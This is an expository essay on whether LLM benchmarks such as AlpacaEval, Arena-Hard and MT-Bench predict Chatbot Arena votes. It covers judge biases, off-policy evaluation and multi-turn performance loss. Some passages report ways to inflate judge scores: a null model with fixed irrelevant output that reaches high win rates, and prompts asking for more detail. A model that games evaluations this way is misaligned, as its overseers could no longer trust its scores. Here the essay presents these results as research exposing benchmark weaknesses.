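A visitor to Chatbot Arena can vote for either of two anonymous models' answers, call a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting before deciding. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its operators fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes to estimate each model's strength. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total at over 3 million.

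Most votes follow a single exchange. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Of these, 1,087,718 (86%) came after one message from the user and one reply from each model. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 French-language votes on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and found that 89% came after a single exchange. The share is lower in Search Arena, which compares models that can search the web. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) reports that 5,103 of 7,000 battles there (73%) had only one turn.

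The Arena is live in that real people write the questions and judge the answers, but a typical vote compares two single replies, as AlpacaEval 2 does. Even the longer battles differ from ordinary use, because the visitor sends each follow-up to both models. Suppose the couple planning a trip to Lisbon got an itinerary from Model A and a question about their budget from Model B. Their next message would have to respond to both the itinerary and the question.

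### How closely the suites follow the votes

Researchers usually measure the agreement with a Spearman rank correlation. One ranks the same $n$ models by the suite and by the Arena, and takes the difference $d_i$ between model $i$'s two ranks. If there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1.

Dubois and colleagues calculated this for 38 models and found that length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is likely but not certain, because a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

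Li and colleagues used a more demanding sample, the 20 highest-ranked Arena models that also appeared on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in April 2024. They reported several measures of agreement with the Arena's English-language ranking, including Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Readers can use tau to work out how many of the 190 possible pairs each suite reversed.

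| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.800 | 0.779 | 0.642 |
| Pairs in the opposite order, of 190 | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |

The last measure adds a point when a suite and the Arena both rank two models in the same order with confidence, subtracts a point when they rank them in opposite orders with confidence, and adds nothing when either doesn't separate the models with confidence. MT-Bench scores badly mainly because it separates only 22.6% of pairs, which its Spearman correlation of 0.899 barely reflects.

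Arena-Hard's abstract reports a correlation of 98.6% with human votes. Li and colleagues got that figure by adjusting both the suite's scores and the votes for style, and by using only Arena votes on hard English prompts. In the plain comparison, the correlation was 93.2%.

Agreement also depends on which model is the judge. Arena-Hard's correlation with the Arena was 0.952 when Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus, and 0.705 with Llama-3-70B. Combining GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini gave the highest correlation, 0.965, and reduced the judges' tendency to favour models from their own developer.

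The choice of prompts can matter even more. Li and colleagues built a second benchmark by applying their quality filter to WildChat, and compared it with 250 WildChat prompts drawn at random. The filtered set had a correlation of 0.915 with the Arena ranking, and the random set only 0.455. The filter worked, but the result also suggests that a sample of ordinary requests may rank models differently from the Arena. Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 58.3% on planning travel itineraries. Hard technical prompts separate models more clearly, but a ranking based on them may be a poor guide to which model plans trips better.

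Chiang and colleagues also checked individual verdicts by having two experts re-label Arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The experts agreed with Arena users in 73% to 83% of cases, with a GPT-4 judge in 76% to 81%, and with each other in 79% to 90%. By this measure, the judge did about as well as the users.

These percentages look better than they are, because the contests were lopsided. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 81.2% with Arena users and 89.4% with the first expert. If one leaves ties aside, two people voting at random with those frequencies would agree in

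$$0.812 \times 0.894 + 0.188 \times 0.106 \approx 0.75$$

of cases, and the actual agreement was 72.8%. The GPT-4 judge did better, agreeing with the same expert 81.0% of the time where chance would give about 73%. Against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closer contest, the crowd also beat chance, with 73.8% and 83.1% agreement against roughly 67% and 71%. Votes and verdicts do carry information about individual answers, then, but less than a headline of "up to 83% agreement" suggests.

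### Why this says little about two versions of one model

A high rank correlation is compatible with a great many errors between neighbours. Take 38 models and suppose that a suite swaps first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list. It gets all 19 of those close contests wrong. Every $d_i$ is 1 or −1, the squares add up to 38, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{38 \times 1443} \approx 0.996.$$

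That correlation is higher than the 0.98 reported for AlpacaEval. It is high because the suite still ranks the first model above the thirtieth, which is easy. The AlpacaEval leaderboard of March 2024, for example, ranged from models with a plain win rate of about 2% to GPT-4 Turbo at 50%.

Method papers compare versions of one starting model, so small score differences matter in them. The five variants in the RainbowPO paper, for example, spanned about ten points on AlpacaEval 2, and some steps between them were only one to three points. The published correlations include hardly any pairs like these. Testing whether a three-point gain between versions of one model predicts human votes would require putting many such versions on the Arena and counting the votes.

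Small differences between versions are hard to detect because they require many votes. If users prefer the new version to the old one 52% of the time, it takes about 2,400 decisive votes between the two to shrink the 95% margin of error to two points. In Li and colleagues' sample, the Arena could separate only 85.8% of the 190 model pairs.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) reports that its best model, trained from Gemma-2-9B, ranked first in live votes on Chatbot Arena among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This makes it unlikely that the model's high benchmark scores were only a quirk of the judge. But the rank reflects the starting model and the training data as well as the method. Isolating SimPO's contribution would require comparing the model in live votes with the same starting model trained with DPO on the same data.

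There is another reason to doubt that results from unrelated models apply to siblings. Among unrelated models, a fuller and better-organised answer often comes from a more capable model. But a training method can change the style of a model's answers without changing much else, and then style is no longer a reliable sign of ability. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, tested this on Tulu 2, a family of open models available in three sizes, with and without DPO training. They compared the models on AlpacaEval and on AdapAlpaca, a modified version that picks a baseline answer of about the same length as the tested one. DPO improved the win rate on both, but by more on the original, because part of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

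### Raising a score without training anything

Instructions that change a model's style can also change its score. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer "with as much detail as possible", or to be as concise as possible while keeping the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo's plain win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Length control narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%.

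Length control worked less well for some other models. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 still rose from a score of 21.6% when asked for concise answers to 33.8% when asked for detailed ones, and Claude 2.1 rose from 18.2% to 30.3%. Some of that increase is presumably fair, since a terse answer can leave out something useful. But one extra sentence in the prompt also raised Claude 2.1 five points above the score for its ordinary answers, a gain that would count as respectable in the method papers.

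Hu and colleagues designed a prompt to elicit both more information and better reasoning. It raised GPT-4's plain win rate on AlpacaEval from 50.00% to 70.16% and Llama-3-70B's from 34.32% to 56.50%. But when they pasted each of GPT-4's answers three times in a row, the win rate fell below 50%. The judge apparently rewarded additional content, which usually makes answers longer, rather than length itself.

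The designers of the suites have responded to this problem mainly with statistical corrections. Arena-Hard's style control adds the stylistic differences between two answers to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the two models' strengths, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the answers in feature $f$ (length, headers, bold text or lists), and $\gamma_f$ is the strength of that feature's association with winning. The corrected ranking uses only the $\xi$ values. Li and colleagues tested this correction on Llama-3.1-70B, which scored 44.5 on Arena-Hard by default and 53.5 when they told it to give more detail. With style control the scores were 41.7 and 39.8, so asking for more detail no longer raised the score.

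Dubois and colleagues also tested how well their penalty on the length coefficient keeps truncated answers from inflating the score. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. This useless system had a plain win rate of 3.7%. Length control without the penalty raised it to 25.9%. Adding the penalty lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate.

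In the most extreme result, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a "null model", which gives the same irrelevant output to every prompt, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. This was a deliberate attack, so it gives no reason to suspect ordinary method papers of cheating. But it exposed a weakness that the benchmarks' high correlations with the Arena had not revealed, because none of the models in those samples was exploiting it. A correlation describes only the models it was measured on, and training hard against a similar judge may produce a different kind of model.

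### Style and substance

Length and formatting are the easiest biases to correct because they are easy to measure. Factual accuracy is harder. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered all the Arena-Hard answers of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO, changing one aspect at a time, and had GPT-4o mini, as the judge, score them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
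| --- | --- |
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The two changes aren't equally large, since the researchers altered only one fact in each answer, whereas the sarcasm ran through the whole text. Still, the couple in Lisbon would be better off with a rude assistant than with one that sent them to the airport on the wrong day, yet this judge clearly scored the answers with a factual error above the sarcastic ones.

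Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to grade style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness separately. Across the models, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Each judge gave both the overall score and the separate grades, so a good overall impression could have raised the style grade instead of the reverse, and the correlations don't show that the judges looked only at style. The experiment with altered answers is better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed.

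They also compared eight leading models across different kinds of benchmark. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, a large collection of tests with known correct answers. With so few models, a standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about 0.2 to 1.0 for the first correlation and −0.4 to 0.9 for the second, so the contrast could be partly luck. To get firmer evidence, Feuer and colleagues assembled SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety and contains 152,380 items. They report that judges' preferences did not correlate with results on these tests.

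A judge that likes confident, well-formatted answers and misses errors can still be a good substitute for voters. If voters do the same, the judge will predict their votes very well.

### How good a reference the votes are

Voters do seem to behave this way. Users agreed with experts less often than experts agreed with each other, and Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They also expected the site to attract mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and warned that its prompts might not represent professional or specialised use.

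On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how an answer's presentation relates to its chance of winning, after accounting for which model wrote it. One standard deviation more bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary with 16.8% higher odds. For two evenly matched answers, that means a chance of about 53% or 54% instead of 50%. These effects are small in a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by ten or more places on the leaderboard, including gpt-oss-120b, which fell 48 places.

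It is unclear whether the adjusted ranking is better. A longer answer may win because it is more complete, and adjusting for length would then remove some of the quality the ranking is supposed to measure. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted one reflected capability more closely. They recommend publishing the two side by side. Style control on Arena-Hard may also remove some of the quality being measured.

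They found that the association between bold text and winning was much smaller when users voted after several turns, while the association with vocabulary hardly changed. This may be because users decide whether to continue, so longer conversations may involve different people and questions. It is also possible that formatting impresses people less once they have had to use the answer. If so, a reference made up mostly of single exchanges would overstate the appeal of formatting.

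Voters also became harder to please over time, though model rankings stayed mostly intact. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of unchanged models for over a year. On the same pair, the share of voters who marked both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters also chose this option more often over time, so a change in who visited the site can't fully explain the rise. Among votes that picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share stayed flat.

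This supports using votes to rank models and win rates to summarise them. It also means that a developer can't learn from a win rate whether users would be satisfied. In the average month, about one voter in six rejected both answers. Because voters' standards rose as models improved, that share was nearly the same in August 2024 (20.6% of all battles) as in May 2023 (19.4%), even though an average model from the later month would be expected to beat one from the earlier month 78% of the time.

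Other work casts doubt on the ranking itself. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena rankings are sensitive to which models the site samples and how. It also argued that old comparisons stop representing current performance as prompts change and models are retired. Chen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which dropping a handful of votes could change which model came first. These problems leave the broad order of strong and weak models intact but affect the top few places and other close contests, where a researcher would most want to use the Arena to check a small gain on an offline suite.

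### Whether accuracy on stored pairs predicts good answers

Accuracy on stored pairs is open to the same bias towards length. Hu and colleagues found that the preferred responses in 14 widely used preference datasets were generally longer than the rejected ones. They then had ten reward models score three versions of GPT-4's answers. The average reward was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones. A system that always picked the longer response would probably beat chance on many of these datasets while ignoring the content.

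*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) examined how ranking accuracy relates to the answers a model writes. It counted a pair as correct if the model gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, which is a stricter test for a DPO-trained model than comparing implicit rewards. Most of the preference-trained models they tested got fewer than 60% of pairs right on common datasets. Accuracy correlated strongly with win rate while a model remained close to its reference model. The correlation may depend on this closeness because a model that has moved far from its reference writes responses unlike any in the stored pairs, so its ranking of those pairs is less relevant to what it writes.

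The results are better for reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) reported that scores on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, correlate highly with performance in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes several answers and the reward model chooses one. The test closely resembles this use, because in both cases the reward model picks from a set of finished responses. But benchmarks can disagree when they are used to compare trained chat models. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Gemma-2-9B, RewardBench 2 and AlpacaEval 2 ranked DPO and SimPO in opposite orders.

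## What a stored conversation cannot reveal in principle

A vote after a single exchange covers only what a reply is worth by itself. A user with a task to finish also cares where the reply leads. Li and colleagues, in their survey of multi-turn conversation, describe the quality of a turn as depending on how it shapes later turns as well as on how helpful it is at the time. The value of giving reply $r$ after history $h$ therefore has two parts:

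$$Q(h,r) = u(h,r) + \mathbb{E}\big[\text{value of the later turns} \mid h, r\big].$$

A stored conversation shows what happened after only one reply, the one the assistant gave. If the assistant asked a couple planning a trip to Lisbon about their budget, the record contains their answer but not their reaction to an itinerary with a hotel at 220 euros a night, because they never saw one.

A stored conversation doesn't contain the user's reaction to any reply the assistant didn't give. This is a missing-data problem, just as a patient's file doesn't show how she would have done on a drug she didn't take. More data of the same kind doesn't solve it. A million conversations in which the assistant always asked about the budget contain no reactions to an assistant that guessed. A better judge model doesn't solve it either, because the missing reactions still aren't in the data.

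### A guess against a question

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. Model A picks a reading and answers, so it is right half the time. After a wrong guess, the user corrects it with probability $p$. A correction leads to success 90% of the time and costs the user 0.1 in time and annoyance, so it is worth 0.8 on average. A user who doesn't correct the guess gets nothing. The value of Model A is

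$$V_A = 0.5 + 0.5 \times p \times (0.9 - 0.1) = 0.5 + 0.4p.$$

Model B asks which reading the user meant. The question always costs 0.1. The user answers 90% of the time, and success is then 95% likely:

$$V_B = 0.9 \times 0.95 - 0.1 = 0.755.$$

Model A is better only if $p$, the share of users who correct a wrong guess, exceeds $0.255/0.4$, or about 0.64. Model B leads by 0.135 if $p$ is 30%, and Model A leads by 0.105 if it is 90%.

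The request and the two replies don't determine $p$. Two groups of users could send the same request, and one group might usually object to a wrong guess while the other usually gave up. A judge that sees only the text has to give the same verdict for both groups, so it will be wrong about one of them. A judge that counts only the immediate result of each reply would value the guess at 0.5 and the question at −0.1, and would prefer Model A whatever the value of $p$. A judge that always favors clarifying questions would prefer the question even when guessing is better.

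Logs of real conversations can fill part of the gap. Model A's logs would show only how often users correct a wrong guess, and Model B's only how often they answer a question. Comparing the two models requires logs of both guesses and questions, given to similar users. Even then, $p$ may depend on wording. An itinerary that opens with "assuming you have about 1,000 euros" probably gets more corrections than one that leaves the assumption unstated, so a figure from one model's guesses may not apply to another's.

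### Reweighting logged conversations

When the logs do contain both kinds of reply, a standard way to use them is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged conversations that the new model would have been more likely to produce. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, define the weight for one step as the probability of the logged action under the new model divided by its probability under the model that produced the log.

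For example, suppose the logged assistant asked a question in one third of cases and guessed in the rest, while the new assistant would ask in two thirds. Conversations with a question get a weight of 2, and conversations with a guess get a weight of 0.5. If $p$ is 0.3, a question is worth 0.755 and a guess 0.62, and the weighted average comes out at

$$\tfrac13 \times 2 \times 0.755 + \tfrac23 \times 0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.71,$$

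which is exactly what the new assistant would achieve. The method works here, provided the logged assistant sometimes did everything the new one might do. If it never asked questions, there would be nothing to reweight.

Longer conversations cause trouble because the weight of a whole conversation is the product of the weights of its turns. In this example, the mean squared weight for one turn is $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 0.25 = 1.5$. If that holds at every turn regardless of what came before, the mean squared weight for a conversation of $T$ turns is $1.5^T$, which is 7.6 after five turns and 58 after ten. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged conversations by this figure to estimate how many conversations with the new assistant would be equally informative. By that rule, 1,000 logged conversations of ten turns are as informative as about 17 with the new assistant.

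The estimate is so poor because a few conversations dominate it. In the ten-turn case, fewer than 8% of the logged conversations carry 79% of the total weight. A conversation in which the assistant asks a question at every turn has a weight of 1,024 and occurs about once in every 59,000 conversations.

The problem is much worse for real replies than for a choice between two actions. The weight for a logged reply is the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. If the new model gives each of the reply's 200 tokens 5% more probability than the old model did, the weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models from logs without these ratios, describes them as hard to estimate and highly unstable for long responses. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*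 (2017) had already named dialogue systems as an application where the exponential growth of the variance is a serious limitation.

Statisticians have several ways to reduce the variance, but all of them are awkward to apply to conversation. One is to weight each turn's outcome using only the turns up to that point. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this reduces the variance under certain conditions, but not always. *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (Xie, Ma and Wang, 2019) avoids the long product by estimating how often the new system would reach each state. That works well when different episodes pass through the same states, as in a board game or a maze. If the state is the whole history of a conversation, hardly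 any state occurs twice. A tester could reduce each history to a short summary such as "budget known" or "budget unknown", but would then have to assume that nothing else in the history matters.

Another approach is to fit a model of how users respond and evaluate the new assistant against it. Jiang and Li warn that the bias of such a model is hard to measure from the data. Their own doubly robust method combines a fitted model with reweighting. For a single step, with $\hat V$ the predicted value of the new system, $\hat R$ the predicted reward for the logged action and $\rho$ the weight, the estimate is

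$$V_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s) + \rho\,\big(r - \hat R(s,a)\big).$$

The weight now multiplies only the prediction error, so large weights distort the estimate less when the predictions are good. The estimate is also unbiased if the weights are correct. But Jiang and Li show that even with perfect value predictions, its variance over many steps can stay high if what happens after each action is very random. People's replies to an assistant are probably that random.

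*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) drops the weights and uses a learned model to simulate what would happen under the new agent, replacing the missing reaction with a predicted one. In the example, the verdict would be right only if the simulated value of $p$ fell on the correct side of 0.64.

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, tried reweighting on a deployed assistant. Seven students used a health coach built on a large Qwen3 model and rated 280 of its replies. To keep the weights manageable, the researchers reduced each reply to two choices: which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it answered concisely or in detail. They also capped the weights at 50.

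Always using a tool had the highest estimated total value, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. Never using one scored 0.044, with an interval from −0.045 to 0.198. The intervals overlap, and the order depends on how one combines the rewards. Never using a tool did better on both the unweighted objective score and user satisfaction. More importantly for conversation, the analysis treats every turn as a separate decision. Leaving out the effect of a reply on later turns made reweighting feasible, but Ozolcer and Bae "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value".

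### How errors accumulate

A fixed history also cannot show what happens when a model continues from its own mistakes. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) studies this problem in programs that learn to act by copying an expert, including one that learned to drive in a racing game. The expert's recordings mostly show a car on the road. If the program drifts onto the grass, it faces situations the recordings rarely or never include, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

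The main result compares the total cost $J$ of the learner $\pi$ with that of the expert $\pi^*$ over $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encountered, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1. A fixed-history test measures something very similar to $\varepsilon$, because it gives the model a history that somebody else produced.

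*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple explanation of the squared term. With an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and a learner that never recovers fails at that step and every later one, which is $T-t+1$ steps in total. At an error rate of 1%, such a learner fails on average at about 2.0 steps out of 20 and 7.2 out of 40. If mistakes did not affect later steps, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

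That is the worst case. Ross and colleagues also show that if the expert could take over after any mistake and limit the extra cost to $u$, the learner's total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows linearly with $T$ when $u$ doesn't depend on $T$. But $\varepsilon$ must then be the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into, and a fixed history doesn't provide those situations. In conversation, recovery often depends on the user. The Lisbon couple correct the model when they reply that the hotel is too expensive, and $p$ is the probability that they do.

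Later theory makes the quadratic growth look less inevitable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses learners trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a learner for giving low probability to what the expert did. Language models normally learn to imitate text with this loss. If the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's and isn't too complex, and the total reward for an episode stays within a fixed range, the number of recordings needed doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. Quadratic growth can remain when the expert acts randomly and rewards add up at every step, or when the learner has separate parameters for each step. The second case doesn't apply to a language model, which uses the same parameters at every turn.

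Foster and colleagues' result concerns how much data a learner needs, and it is encouraging for training on recordings. But a tester still can't convert an error rate on recorded histories into performance in use, because the worst-case gap between the two remains. None of these theorems directly covers an assistant trained on preferences, which has no single expert to copy. They explain how an assistant could score well on fixed histories and still converse poorly, but they don't show how often this happens.

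Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models for the effect directly. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B answering without a reasoning stage, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%.

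To find out why, they edited the models' chat histories so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Making the models larger didn't remove the effect. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

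So a test with clean histories can overstate the ability of a model that answers directly, while a reasoning model may lose little when the history contains mistakes. The task was artificial, and no user pointed out mistakes, but the experiment isolates the effect of errors in the history, which a fixed-history benchmark normally holds constant. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for calling software functions during a conversation, lists the same concern among its limitations. At each turn, the model sees the correct earlier turns and can pick up the expected style from them, which may inflate its scores on later turns.

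### When a fixed test is enough

Fixed tests can still be useful for choosing between replies when both replies have the same effect on what the user does next. The later turns then contribute equally to both values and cancel out, so the judge only has to compare what the replies are worth by themselves. This happens, for example, when someone wants a sentence translated and then closes the window. Most Arena visitors are in a similar position because they vote after one exchange, which helps explain how a suite can predict their votes well without containing any information about $p$.

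Two replies don't need identical later effects for a fixed test to compare them correctly. If one reply is right and the other is badly wrong, the immediate difference will usually outweigh any difference in what follows. Fixed tests are most likely to be wrong when the replies are close in quality but lead to different next messages, as when one reply guesses and the other asks a question.

A fixed test also works if the judge can estimate the later consequences accurately enough to pick the better model. In the example, the judge doesn't need the exact value of $p$. If 90% of users correct wrong guesses and the judge assumes 70%, it still correctly prefers Model A. If the true figure is 50%, the same assumption leads it to value Model A at 0.78 instead of 0.70 and pick the wrong model. The same condition applies to people who label training pairs with later turns in mind.

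A judge's mistakes about how users would respond may not average out over a large benchmark. A judge that overestimates users' willingness to correct an assistant will probably do so on most ambiguous prompts, so adding prompts makes the score more precise but not more accurate. Checking the judge's assumption requires observing what users do after an assistant guesses wrong.

### Replacing one turn of a real conversation

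One option between an isolated prompt and a live conversation is to take a real conversation, remove one of the assistant's replies and have a new model write a replacement. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with PersTurnBench in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*.

The study used 1,833 Chinese-language conversations in which 115 people, many of them students, planned recipes, gifts, trips or a course of learning with an assistant and rated its replies from 1 to 5. The benchmark consists of 300 turns from 90 of these people. At each turn, the tested model receives the real conversation up to that point and writes the next reply. A judge model, Qwen3-8B, then predicts how that user would rate the reply. It bases this prediction on a summary of the user's ratings in other kinds of task, including what separated a 3 from a 4 for that person.

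Giving the judge a real person's history recovers some of what an isolated prompt leaves out, such as whether the user wants a short recommendation or every step. It also improves the judge's predictions. On 6,474 rated replies, they had a correlation of 0.36 with the users' own ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best judge without personal information.

A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings. Averaging over 300 turns reduces random errors, but not a consistent bias toward one model's style. The judge rated the best models' replies above the original assistant's in roughly 42% to 46% of cases and rarely rated them worse, but nobody asked the original users whether they agreed.

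The user never responds to the tested model's new reply. If the recorded assistant asked the Lisbon couple about their budget and the tested model gives an itinerary instead, the judge can predict how much the couple would like it but can't observe whether they would object to the hotel. Replacing the assistant's next reply instead has the same drawback as WildBench, because the recorded assistant has already asked about the budget.

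The ratings may contain a little information about consequences, because participants gave them after the conversation ended. A participant who found out at turn six that an early suggestion was useless could rate it lower. But the judge sees only the conversation up to the replaced turn, so it would have to predict that the suggestion would prove useless, and the correlation of 0.36 doesn't show whether it can.

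Wang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They designed the single replacement so that every model would face the same situation, and they leave how users adapt over several turns to interactive studies. They describe PersTurnBench as a way to screen models before recruiting people for new conversations, not as a substitute for those conversations.

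## Experiments that spread one task over several turns

Giving a model the same task in one message and then spread over several can show whether good single replies lead to good conversations. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, with 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores fell by 39% on average when the details of a task arrived over several messages.

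### How the experiment works

The researchers started with instructions from existing benchmarks, each containing everything the model needs. A language model cut every instruction into short pieces, which the paper calls shards, and reworded them as chat messages. Laban and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives an example based on a school arithmetic problem. The pieces are:

- the question, which is how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight;
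- the fight is with his sister;
- he makes 20 snowballs an hour;
- he wants 60;
- two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the goal, and the others can come in any order. Eight of Jay's snowballs melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has seen only the first four pieces would reasonably answer three hours. It then has to change that answer when the user mentions the melting.

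To check that no information had been lost, the researchers ran each instruction ten times in its original form, ten times as a bulleted list of its pieces, and ten times with the list shuffled. They threw out any instruction for which either list scored below 80% of the original, then reviewed the rest by hand.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees the whole instruction and reveals at most one piece per turn, choosing the one that best fits what the assistant has just said. If the assistant asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can tell it. The assistant isn't told that more details are coming. Each time it offers a complete answer, a program grades it, and the conversation ends when an answer is correct or the pieces run out. The best answer counts, so the assistant can have several tries, whereas a single-message test allows only one. The researchers read a sample of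 the conversations and found that mistakes by the simulator or the grading software had worked against the assistant in fewer than 2% of them.

Every model did the tasks in three ways: with the original instruction, with the instruction reworded as a list of pieces in one message, and with those pieces given one per turn. The list is the control because it has the same pieces as the conversation but gives them all at once. If a model does well on the list and badly in conversation, the rewording can't be the cause.

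The six tasks, with 90 to 120 instructions each, were writing Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, solutions to arithmetic problems, captions for tables, and summaries of about twenty documents. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025 or earlier.

### How far the scores fell

Every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest, had these scores out of 100:

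| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The 39% is a relative drop. Dividing each task's one-piece-per-turn score by its original score gives ratios that average 61% across tasks and models. GPT-4.1's ratios average 62%, which corresponds to a loss of about 27 points per task.

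Scores on the list averaged 95% of those on the original, partly because the filter had removed instructions that scored poorly as lists. The filter doesn't weaken the comparison between the list and the conversation, because both use the pieces that passed. Presenting the same content as a conversation instead of a list made a large difference to scores.

Single-message scores still predicted the overall order of the models fairly well. When each model's published scores are averaged over the five tasks that all 15 completed, the Spearman correlation between original-instruction and conversation scores is about 0.90. But as with the Arena correlations, single-message scores can still be badly misleading about particular pairs of models. On tool calls, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.8 and Cohere's Command A scored 98.5 with the original instruction, but they scored 36.3 and 72.0 in conversation.

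The experiment grades answers against references or fixed criteria, and nobody chooses the better of two replies, so it doesn't test a preference benchmark directly. Its single-message condition does resemble Arena-Hard, though, whose filter favours prompts that need no clarification. The experiment leaves out creative writing and other open-ended requests, so it can't show whether spreading them over several turns harms the answers in the same way.

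### The same average with a different spread

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times to measure this. If $S$ is the set of scores from the ten runs, they define

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S),$$

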